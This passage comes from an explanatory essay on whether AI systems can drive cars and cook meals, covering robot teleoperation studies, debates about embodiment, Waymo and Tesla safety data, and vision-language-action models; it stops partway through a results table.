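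Slow learning matters less to a company selling robotaxis, because it can train one system for 15 years and then copy it into every car, while each teenager has to learn from scratch. The system may be very useful as a result, but it still learns slowly.

### When a person steers the robot

Engineers can test whether a robot's hardware is limiting it by having a person control it, which is called teleoperation. If the person can cook with the robot and the software can't, the arms are good enough, and the robot lacks something the person supplied. If the person also fails, better software probably won't help.

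In an early example, Fu, Zhao and Finn (2024, *Mobile ALOHA*) built a robot for $32,000 by mounting two arms with simple grippers on a wheeled base. The operator, strapped to the base at the waist, rolls it along by walking and moves a second pair of arms, which the robot's own arms copy. The robot's arms are fairly crude, since each can lift only 750 grams and is accurate only to within 5 to 8 millimetres. Yet with a person in control, the robot could crack eggs, mince garlic, sear and flip a chicken thigh, and work long enough to cook a three-course meal.

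Operators didn't need much practice either. Fu and colleagues recruited eight computer science students who had never used the robot, gave them three minutes to play with it, showed them two tasks and let them try each one five times. The average time for wiping up spilled wine fell from 46 seconds to 28, and for putting a pot in a cabinet from 75 seconds to 36. By then the students were nearly as fast as an expert.

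Fu and colleagues also trained software to run the robot on its own by imitating human demonstrations, with 20 to 50 demonstrations per task. On six of the seven tasks, it succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts. The seventh was to cook one shrimp. The robot had to pour oil into a hot pan, add the shrimp, flip it with a spatula and tip it into a bowl. It poured the oil and added the shrimp in all five attempts, but it flipped the shrimp in only three and got it into the bowl in only two. These attempts took place in a kitchen it had trained in, with every object within two centimetres of its usual place.

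Five attempts are very few, and Fu and colleagues think the robot would have done better with more than 20 demonstrations. Robots have also improved since 2024. But the person and the software used the same arms, so the arms can't explain why the person cooked a three-course meal and the software cooked only two shrimps.

The cameras might explain some of the gap between the operators and the software. The operators stood in the room, saw the pan directly and could feel through the strap when the robot bumped into something. The software had only the images from three webcams and the positions of the robot's joints. It struggled to get the shrimp into a white bowl on a white table, which might also have been awkward for a person using the same webcams. A stricter comparison would limit the operators to the camera images.

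Some failures are caused by a robot's hardware, and a more intelligent controller would not prevent them. Mobile ALOHA's arms sit at a fixed height, so ovens and low cupboards are hard to reach whoever is in control. Physical Intelligence found that its robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and that it couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

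The experiment also provides very little evidence about general-purpose models. The software that cooked the shrimp had learned only that task, by imitation, and had no concept of a meal, so its failure doesn't show what a large language model understands about cooking. Testing that would require giving a general-purpose model the same controls the students had and seeing how far it gets in five tries.

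### Is controlling a hand part of thinking?

Someone could accept the comparison and still say that the robot didn't lack intelligence. The operator added steady, well-judged movement, which may be a bodily skill. A person with a tremor who drops an egg hasn't made a mistake in reasoning, and a violin student who understands everything the teacher says may still be unable to play a scale.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, reject the objection that motor control belongs to robotics rather than AI. They say the same argument could exclude vision and language, until only abstract planning and reasoning remained. Early AI research worked on those for decades, and they think it showed how much of the difficulty this approach had left out. They add that even planning depends on the body. A robot can't plan a route through a building unless it knows how much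 headroom it needs and whether the floor will bear its weight.

The first of these replies is a problem for anyone who, like Hendrycks and colleagues, counts seeing but not moving as mental. Noticing that a shrimp has stuck to the pan and tilting the spatula to free it are both fast and mostly unconscious, and it isn't obvious why only the noticing should count as mental. The second reply is weaker because it shows that a planner must know what a body can do, and the paralysed chef does know what her helper's hands can do.

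Mobile ALOHA also gives a reason to doubt that movement is only a matter of carrying out a plan. Fu and colleagues replayed the recorded movements from a successful demonstration, with every object back in its original position, but the robot never completed a task this way. Its wheels were too imprecise, and a single half-turn could leave it more than 10 centimetres out of place. To succeed, the software had to keep tracking where things were and correcting the robot's movements. A definition of AGI can still leave out this ability, but the ability involves perception and adjustment as well as strength or steadiness.

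### Moravec's paradox

If moving well takes so much unconscious work, people are likely to underestimate how hard it is. Hans Moravec, the robotics researcher after whom the paradox is named, made this point in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement was difficult or impossible.

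Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made the brain extremely good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older, unconscious abilities support it. On this account, catching a ball feels easier than long division because people are much better at it, so how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

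Both sides of the argument about AGI can use Moravec's view. If he was right, flipping a shrimp draws on more of the brain's accumulated ability than playing chess, and a robot that can't do it lacks a large part of what human brains do. But he also described abstract thought as a recent trick that is not all that difficult in itself, which suggests that a machine might acquire it without the abilities that cooking requires.

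In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan doubts the idea that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. He says nobody has ever tested it by taking a broad sample of tasks, rating how hard each is for people and for machines, and plotting the results. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading an undeciphered script. He argues that AI researchers find these tasks uninteresting and mostly ignore them. They focus on tasks where people and machines differ, which makes the two seem like opposites. He also suspects that abstract reasoning isn't a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

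He also gives a good historical example. Computer vision used to be a standard case of a task that was easy for people and hard for machines. Then, around 2012, programs became much better at recognising objects, using ideas that mostly dated from before Moravec's book. The task had been hard for machines, but that was little evidence of what they could ever do.

Physical Intelligence accepts Moravec's paradox but attributes it mainly to a shortage of data. The web has plenty of text about mathematics, but people rarely write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because most people can already do it and it is hard to put into words. If this explanation is right, robots should improve as developers record more movement.

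In October 2025, Posa wrote in *Physical Learning for Robotics* that robots could not match even a toddler's dexterity and that the gap between abstract and physical AI was widening. A month earlier, the roboticist Benjie Holson had published 15 household challenges for robots, including using a key and hanging up a shirt, and expected them to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. The company reported its own results, and "completed" overstates them because the robots failed about half the time. Even so, Holson's forecast, which was based on how hard these tasks had always been, soon proved wrong.

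### Does intelligence need a body at all?

Some philosophers and roboticists think that embodiment, meaning having a body that can sense and act on the world, matters to intelligence itself. Some say that intelligence consists of a body's interactions with its surroundings. Others say that it can only develop through such interactions, even if a mature mind can later manage without them. A more modest view is that physical action is the best evidence of intelligence.

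The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the best-known source for the strongest claim. In the 1980s he built robots with no central model of the world. Layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each connected sensors to motors fairly directly. The robots got around real rooms without the elaborate internal maps that other researchers thought essential. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, describe how Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier built on his work in 1999, arguing that a body's shape, weight and friction do part of the job that people credit to the brain. For example, a springy leg adapts to a bump in the ground before any controller can react.

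In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that everyday understanding rests on bodily skill and a feel for the situation, which nobody can write out as rules. An experienced driver, for example, doesn't consult a rule about when to change gear. Dreyfus was criticising programs that followed explicit rules, and he was largely right about them. Modern models learn from examples instead, so that part of his criticism no longer applies, but his point about the body might still apply.

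Models without bodies now do a great deal that looks intelligent, which is a problem for the strongest claim, that intelligence consists in bodily action. Johnson lists gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and reports that judges in a 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real humans as human. If the claim were true, solving an olympiad problem in text would take no intelligence, which few people would accept. Hawking is also a problem for this view. Its defenders can answer that he still had a living body that could see and feel, but by that standard nearly every living person counts as embodied, and the claim does little except exclude machines by definition.

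Jiang and colleagues attribute the claim about development to the psychologist Linda Smith, who proposed in 2005 that thinking grows out of a child's interaction with the world. Infants, for example, learn how objects behave by touching and moving them. Hawking is a much weaker counterexample to this claim, because he became ill as a young man, after a childhood of walking and handling things. People who have never been able to use their limbs are a better counterexample. They can grow up with ordinary intelligence, which suggests that handling objects isn't essential, though they still see, hear and feel, and other people carry them around.

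Tan and Jaiswal apply the developmental claim to machines and argue that AGI cannot emerge without embodiment, because language leaves out most of what people with bodies already know. For example, "Pork belly can be eaten" is true only if someone has cooked it. Any explanation of why a banana of a certain colour is safe to eat ends up relying on people having eaten similar bananas and been fine.

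In 2023, they pointed to language models' invented facts and poor results on common-sense tests. GPT-5 later more than doubled GPT-4's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests without having a body, so at least some of what models lacked in 2023 did not depend on one. But these models learned from text written by people who do have bodies. Their success shows that a system can do without a body when others have supplied the experience, but not how much of that experience gets into the text. Very little of the experience of skilled movement seems to, since the model with no robot training completed none of Physical Intelligence's tasks.

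The two sides disagree less than they seem to. LeCun thinks a system must learn how the physical world behaves, but he wants it to learn this largely from video and other sensor data, which doesn't require a body. Tan and Jaiswal count a virtual environment as embodiment, so a model that practised only in a simulated kitchen might satisfy them.

Their claim about evidence is stronger. Since there is no agreed test for AGI, they say, the question will be settled by what convinces people, and most careful researchers won't be convinced until an AI has operated a robot in uncontrolled surroundings for a long time. In a real kitchen, the AI has to work out which facts matter, whereas the writer of an exam question has already chosen them. The pan also keeps heating while the AI works out what to do, and conditions vary from one evening to the next.

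This prediction hasn't held up very well, because Chen and colleagues declared themselves convinced without any robot. It is still sound advice about evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to deny that a paralysed person is intelligent. A robot that cooked in strangers' homes for months would show planning, perception and recovery from mistakes together. Failure would be much less informative, at least until someone had checked whether the robot's gripper could hold the pan.

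### Is human intelligence general?

All of these arguments take human intelligence as the standard, but Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, say that human intelligence isn't general. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival and that people are poor at most others. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, who would lose to a program that isn't hard to write. People call him good at chess only because they compare him with other people. The paper argues that human abilities feel complete because people can't perceive the tasks they are unable to do.

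Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis argued that a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

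They are probably right about the fraction, but it isn't a very useful measure, because most of those problems interest no one. Chen and colleagues call the view that even humans lack general intelligence coherent, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". The view is mainly an objection to the word "general". Even if people are specialists, it still makes sense to ask whether a machine matches them in their speciality. If human intelligence is whatever evolution shaped for survival, physical skill matters even more to that comparison, because moving about safely and preparing food are more central to such intelligence than olympiad mathematics.

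Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't. This includes physical tasks, and they criticise a definition of Hassabis's partly because it seems to leave out walking. But the system doesn't need to have learned every task already, and they expect the best results from specialists, such as one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry. They would measure how quickly the system learns, so a machine that had never driven could meet their standard if it learned fast enough once it was put in a car.

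## Can AI systems drive a car, and does a specialised driver count?

Specialised AI systems already drive cars with nobody at the wheel on streets their developers have mapped in advance, and on those streets they have fewer injury crashes per mile than people do. General-purpose models have done much less. Driving is a useful test of thinking because the car does nearly all the physical work. The driver only has to set the steering, accelerator and brake, and a computer can set all three precisely, so poor physical control can't explain a mistake such as entering a closed road.

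### How a driverless car works

Most driverless cars repeat a cycle of five steps many times a second. Suppose one is coming up behind a cyclist who is about to reach a parked van.

1. Sensors measure the surroundings. Cameras pick up colours, signs and lights, and radar measures how fast things are moving. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, so a pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away.
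2. Recognition software turns the measurements into a list of objects, here a van and a cyclist. It also compares the scene with a stored map to work out which lane the car is in.
3. Prediction software estimates what each object will do over the next few seconds. It might give an 80% chance that the cyclist swings out around the van and a 20% chance that she stops behind it.
4. Planning software generates possible paths and scores each one for danger, delay, discomfort and broken traffic rules. Waiting behind the cyclist costs a few seconds, while overtaking now could hit her, so the car waits.
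5. Control software turns the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking. By then the scene has changed slightly, and the cycle starts again.

*Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* cites a review which found that a self-driving car with a full set of sensors can still perform poorly if its software misinterprets the data or its computer is too slow to process it in time.

Systems trained end to end replace most of these steps with one neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. The network takes in camera images and outputs a path or steering commands. Developers train it largely on recordings of human driving, adjusting it wherever its output differs from what the person did. This design can preserve useful detail that separate steps would lose. An entry such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead", for example, omits that the cyclist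 has just looked over her shoulder. But errors are harder to trace when engineers have no separate steps to inspect. Tesla has gone a long way towards this design and relies mainly on cameras, whereas Waymo also uses lidar and radar.

Both companies limit their cars to an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, in which a self-driving system is designed to work. Regulators can restrict the cars further. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order did not affect how well the software could drive.

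### How often do driverless cars crash?

The strongest evidence is Waymo's own study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human driver through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. They estimated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and state traffic figures for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

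That matching means the people were driving on similar streets, which answers a common complaint that companies compare their cars on easy streets with people driving everywhere. The table gives Waymo's summary of the reductions in crashes with a reported injury, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---:|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 96% |
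| Involving a pedestrian | 92% |
| Involving a cyclist | 82% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 82% |

The 95% confidence interval for intersections runs from 87% to 99%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied, though the study may have included too few miles to detect a modest difference in the rarest types.

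Later figures from Waymo cover more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The difference in injury crashes was 841, which implies about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

Waymo supplies the mileage and does the analysis, so outside checks are valuable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial one. It compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, so it doesn't need mileage, but it can't show which group crashes less often. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's for intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes.

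The human crash rate is harder to measure than Waymo's. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* explains that Waymo knows about every crash its cars have, while people don't report all of theirs. Police records alone therefore make human drivers look safer than they are, and any correction for unreported crashes is an estimate.

Empty cars may bias the comparison in Waymo's favour. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. A car driven by a person always has at least one occupant who might get hurt, so the same collision is more likely to count as an injury crash. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is hurt, and according to Understanding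 AI, Waymo's cars had 13 airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, compared with an estimated 78 for human drivers.

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers have roughly one per 80 million miles, so even 270 million miles of human driving would produce only three or four. But there is now strong evidence that Waymo does better than the average driver on the more common kinds of injury crash.

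### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), was reportedly aiming for 8,000 by the end of the year. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. Press counts of its markets range from 13 to 15.

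Tesla is growing quickly from a much smaller base. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November. A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, though. Tesla offers rides only in Texas and Florida.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | About 4,000 in October | More than 1,500 registered in Texas in November |
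| Driverless miles | More than 270 million, to June 2026 | 3.11 million, January to mid-October 2026 |
| Injuries, by the company's own account | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | None |
| Freeways | Passenger rides suspended in November | No reported robotaxi crashes on highways, as rides keep mainly to slower streets |

AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives Tesla's mileage as 3.11 million and says that this excludes trips with a safety monitor in the car. In July, Tesla had claimed only 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Compton's (2026) *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. At Waymo's rate, 3.11 million miles would produce about two injury crashes, so Tesla's record of zero isn't enough to show that it is safer. Tesla's driving is also slow. Across its 43 robotaxi crash reports,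 the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

Waymo's worst problems of 2026 mostly involved unusual situations. In May it recalled vehicles after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

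A person who had never seen a traffic break would probably still understand a row of police cars blocking every lane. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context" (WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026)). Gary Marcus described this weakness in 2022, when he argued that systems trained on common situations would fail in rare ones. Such failures still happen, though the crash figures suggest that they injure fewer people than he might have expected.

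### How much do people still help?

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, said on a podcast that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done". He said there were very few of them and that companies run remote centres whose staff help the cars. In his view, instead of removing the driver, the companies had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He added that he didn't know the full extent of this help.

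Waymo told a US senator in a February 2026 letter that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines (Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)). Its fleet then had several thousand cars. If it had 3,000, there was one agent for about every 43 cars, or for somewhat fewer if some were parked. In 2023, a spokesperson for Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

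The agents advise the car but don't steer it. When a situation is ambiguous, the software sends a request, and an agent looks at the live camera images and answers, usually within seconds. The agent might choose a lane or suggest a path, according to Tangermann in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. The car can reject the advice, and Waymo says the software resolves most requests itself before an agent replies. A separate team in the United States can make a stopped car creep forward at 3 km/h, but as of February it had done so only in training.

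So Karpathy was wrong if he meant that hidden people do most of the driving, because one person can't drive 43 cars. But the agents help with the part that is hardest for the software, which is making sense of an odd situation. To judge how much the cars depend on the agents, an evaluator would need to know how often the cars request help and what would happen if nobody answered. Even if requests are rare on average, they could surge on some days. During a city-wide power cut, for instance, hundreds of cars could meet dark traffic lights at once and all need the same 70 people. San Francisco had a mass power outage in December 2025, and *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that malfunctions during an outage have since brought self-driving cars under public scrutiny there.

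Tesla told the Senate that it uses similar remote staff. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts five interventions by remote operators in recent federal crash reports. Motorhead is a pseudonymous critic of the company, so this count needs independent confirmation.

People also do a lot of work before a car carries its first passenger in a new city. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's safety data comes only from urban roads it had already mapped. Some critics suspect that its engineers also fix problems one place at a time, in which case covering ten times the area might take many more engineers. Waymo's opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on the same day in September is some evidence against this. But it could have hired a separate team for each city, so the launches don't show how much work each one took.

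Karpathy's remark about the small number of cars is more dated than the rest of what he said. A service that provides half a million paid rides a week is hard to call a demonstration, though it is still tiny compared with human driving.

### Why fewer crashes don't mean equal ability

Crash rates measure how safely a system handles the trips it takes. They leave out the trips it can't take and most of what happens on a trip short of a crash, so a low crash rate alone doesn't show that a system can drive.

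*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists Waymo's service areas in 12 metropolitan regions, which total roughly 3,900 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of the area of the United States. In Houston, the service covered about 130 square kilometres, less than a tenth of the city. A newly licensed driver may use nearly every public road in the country, including snowy roads and roads that nobody has mapped in detail. Waymo's software could perhaps manage many of these roads too, since a company may stay away for legal or commercial reasons. But nobody has shown that it can, and the freeway ban followed failures.

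Crash rates also miss the many driving errors that cause no crash. SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reports that more than 20 Waymo cars in Austin and six in Atlanta went past stopped school buses with their stop signs out and lights flashing. None of them hit a child, as far as the report says, so injury statistics would not include these errors. In a separate incident in January 2026, a Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* says CNN found hundreds of alleged cases in which robotaxis ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or ignored emergency road closures. Waymo called the problems largely isolated. A fair comparison would require knowing how often human drivers do the same things, but the cases are still evidence of gaps in ability.

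The human average isn't a very good measure of human ability either. It includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and they cause a large share of serious crashes. A machine that is never impaired and looks in every direction at once can beat that average while understanding the road less well than a sober adult. Its advantage will save lives, but it comes mainly from constant attention, and the argument about AGI is more about how a driver handles unusual situations.

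On that narrower question, the cars don't yet match a competent adult. A person who learns to drive in one town can usually drive in the next without a team to prepare the streets, and can get past roadworks without calling for advice. Yann LeCun's comparison with a teenage learner was about how quickly people learn to drive, which Waymo's crash record doesn't measure.

### Can a general-purpose model drive?

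Waymo's driving system can't translate a contract, so its success is little evidence that one system can do many different things. Showing that would require a general-purpose model that can drive.

Response time is an obvious obstacle. If a model takes two seconds to analyse an image, a car going 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in that time. Developers can use a smaller model, or let a large one choose the route while faster software handles the steering, but either option loses some of the large model's generality.

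The result also depends on the kind of test. In an open-loop test, a model looks at recorded footage and predicts what the driver should do next, and evaluators compare its prediction with what the human driver did. The model's predictions don't change the footage. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what the model sees next, as on a real road, so the model has to correct its own errors. If it drifts sideways by 10 centimetres a second without correcting, a car with 80 centimetres to spare on each side leaves its lane in eight seconds. The same model could score very well in an open-loop test, because every recorded frame would show the car back in the middle of the lane. Mobile ALOHA, the cooking robot, failed for a similar reason when its developers replayed recorded movements.

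In 2024, Waymo's researchers built a research system called EMMA on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. EMMA took camera images as input and wrote out the car's future path as text. It did well at matching recorded driving, but it used no lidar, could process only a few images at a time and needed a lot of computing power. The comparison with recorded driving was an open-loop test, in which EMMA's output didn't steer a car, so the good results didn't show that it could control one.

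Smaller models have driven in closed-loop simulation. SimLingo, a 2025 vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, completed about two-thirds of 220 short routes in a standard simulator test. A learner who failed a third of short routes would not pass a driving test, and a simulator leaves out much of what makes real streets difficult. SimLingo had also trained on a very large number of examples from an expert driving program in the same simulator.

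In both cases, researchers took a model that had learned from images and text and trained it to drive. The earlier learning may have helped, but the result was a specialised driver, so neither case shows what an unmodified model could do. A better test would be to give a model such as GPT-6 Astra the camera images and controls of a simulated car, let it practise for 20 hours, and then have it drive through an unfamiliar town. It should also have to keep its other abilities, because a model that learned to drive but could no longer write an email would not have become more general.

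### Does it count if the model calls a driver?

A general-purpose model doesn't need to learn to drive if it can hand the job to specialised software that already can. If its owner asked it to collect a parcel, it could work out the address, start the driving software and deal with the shop by text, and the owner would see one assistant collecting the parcel.

There are good arguments for counting this combination as one general system. Human brains have specialised parts too. A driver often thinks about something else while older, faster processes keep the car in its lane, and we still say that she can drive. Modern AI products also combine several components, and users have little reason to care where one ends and the next begins. If the test of AGI is what work a system can do, as in Nils Nilsson's employment test, the combination deserves credit for every job it finishes.

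The case against counting a specialised driver is that an AI system that relies on one is like a person who calls a taxi. She gets to the station, but we would not credit her with the driver's skill, and she is stuck if no taxi comes. Marcus made the same objection when he required a single system to pass three of his five tasks. Otherwise, a developer could attach a chatbot to a thousand specialised programs and call the collection general, even though engineers had prepared it for each task separately. The collection would fail at a new task, but a general system ought to be able to handle tasks it wasn't prepared for.

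When a general-purpose model is paired with a specialised driver, whether the model is helping to drive or is just a passenger depends mainly on what it can do when the driving goes wrong. Suppose the specialised driver stops at a line of cones that isn't on its map. If the model can only report that the car has stopped, it is a passenger. The two parts are driving together if the model can use the cameras to recognise that a worker is waving the car through, choose a safe path and remember the closure for the return trip. The evidence would be stronger still if the model could use the driver's data on braking distances to help a customer load a trailer, or could learn to operate a forklift that came with no specialised software.

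Waymo already combines specialised driving software with general-purpose help from people. The software drives, and agents in Arizona or the Philippines advise it on obstacles such as traffic cones. An AI model could replace the agents without having to steer or react in a fraction of a second, since their job only involves looking at camera images and giving advice. Evaluators could test the model on recorded requests, and then in simulation, where its advice would change what happened next. If it did as well as the agents, including when traffic lights fail, there would be a good case that the model and the driving software together count as one general system that can drive within Waymo's service area, though not everywhere a competent adult can.

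## Can AI systems cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen?

Robots can now do many separate kitchen jobs on their own, such as peeling a carrot or making an espresso, but they are still far from cooking dinner in a stranger's house. Probably the closest result of 2026 is a robot that put a sweet potato in an air fryer while a person told it each step. Cooking requires much more physical control from the software than driving does. A car has three main controls, while the software for the two-armed household robots in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) updates 18 or 19 settings 50 times a second.

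### What an omelette demands

Suppose a robot enters a house it has never seen, and the owner asks for a cheese omelette. The robot has to find eggs, butter, cheese, a bowl and a frying pan, some of them behind closed doors, and work out how to turn on the hob. It has to crack the eggs without dropping shell into the bowl and heat the butter until it foams, without burning it. The eggs can go from runny to rubbery in about a minute. Then the robot has to fold the soft omelette without tearing it, get it onto a plate and turn off the heat.

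| Demand | What a language model can already contribute | What takes movement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding things | Guessing that the eggs are in the fridge, recognising a whisk in a photo | Opening drawers, moving the jar that hides the cheese |
| Planning | Nearly all of it, including what to use if there is no butter | Very little |
| Handling soft and slippery objects | Describing how to crack an egg | Cracking, whisking, pouring and folding |
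| Judging doneness | Describing how a set omelette looks, and perhaps recognising one in a photo | Lifting the edge to look underneath |
| Recovering from mistakes | Suggesting a fix, such as scooping out shell with a larger piece of shell | Carrying out the fix before the eggs overcook |

A language model could do most of the planning today, since recipes and advice about substitutes are common in its training text. It is less clear whether it could judge when food is done, because recognising a set omelette through steam at the right moment is harder than describing one. The earlier test with a camera and a human helper could check this without a robot.

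The two kinds of work are also hard to separate in practice. A cook lifts the edge of an omelette to see whether it is brown underneath, so she has to move to get the information she needs for her next decision.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Many of the newest household robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a model that had learned from images and text on the web and trained it to output robot actions. In one test, researchers put a can of Coke on a counter near photos of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she had never appeared in its robot training data. The model combined what it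 had learned about her from the web with a movement it had learned from robot data.

The company Physical Intelligence has developed the idea further in π0.5 and its successor, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7*. If someone asked a robot running π0.7 to put the eggs on the counter, it would repeat a cycle like this:

1. Cameras on the robot's body and wrists take pictures, and sensors measure the positions of its joints.
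2. A slower planning part reads the pictures and the request, and writes the next small job in words, such as "open the fridge door".
3. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look when that job is done. The picture shows details that the words omit, such as where the gripper should hold the handle.
4. A faster part outputs a run of 50 small movements, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots.
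5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, and then the model looks at new pictures and produces another run.

The short runs let the robot correct itself. If the egg box slides as the gripper touches it, the next run starts from the box's new position.

For π0.5, Black and colleagues write the planning and the movement as a product of two probabilities:

P(a, s | o, g) = P(a | o, s) × P(s | o, g)

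Here o is what the robot senses, g is the overall goal, s is the next small job and a is the sequence of movements. The last term is the planner, which chooses a job in light of the goal. The term before it is the movement part, which does not include g. It receives an instruction such as "pick up the pan" but no information about the omelette, so if the planner chooses the wrong job, the arms may still do that job perfectly. In π0.7, the movement part also receives the overall goal.

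Much of the training data for movement comes from recordings of people controlling robots remotely. For π0.5, the company used about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other types of robot and pictures from the web.

Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on between 3 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes that were not in their training data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. So for tidying, at least, an unfamiliar kitchen may be less of an obstacle than Gary Marcus expected when he wrote that every home is different.

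Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on failed and clumsy attempts. People scored each attempt from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. When the robot is working, it is always instructed to perform at a 5 with no mistakes. When the company added worse examples of laundry folding to the training data, performance could fall without these labels but kept improving with them.

### Where these models break

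A common failure is to ignore the instruction. If a robot's training data always shows the same action in the same scene, the model can learn to repeat that action whatever it is asked to do. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) gave the robot model π0.5 different requests in identical scenes. It made almost the same movement whether they asked for the vegetarian item, the dangerous one or everything except the cup.

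π0.7 is better at this. Its training data included moving food from the fridge to the microwave but never the reverse, and it could still do the reverse when asked, provided that it had the generated pictures to work from.

Two other limits matter more for cooking than for tidying. π0.7's inputs are camera images and joint positions, so it has no direct sense of heat, smell or touch, all of which a cook uses. Its camera history is also limited to six earlier images taken a second apart, so a pan that has been heating for four minutes may look just like one that has been heating for one. The planner could track longer waits through its record of earlier jobs, but that record covers what the robot did and wouldn't show how hot the pan has become.

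### The results that come closest to cooking

Most of the household results come from the companies that built the robots. The table lists the main results from Physical Intelligence and Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots.

| Model | Task | New to the robot? | Size of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, April 2025 | Dishes into the sink, items into a drawer, clothes into a basket | Yes, real homes | Three homes, with scores averaged over 10 trials | Consistent success, scored by the share of steps completed |
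| π0.7, April 2026 | Following 3 to 6 instructions in a row, such as tidying and wiping up spills | Yes, four kitchens and two bedrooms | 14 scenarios | A high share of instructions followed, well above π0.5 |
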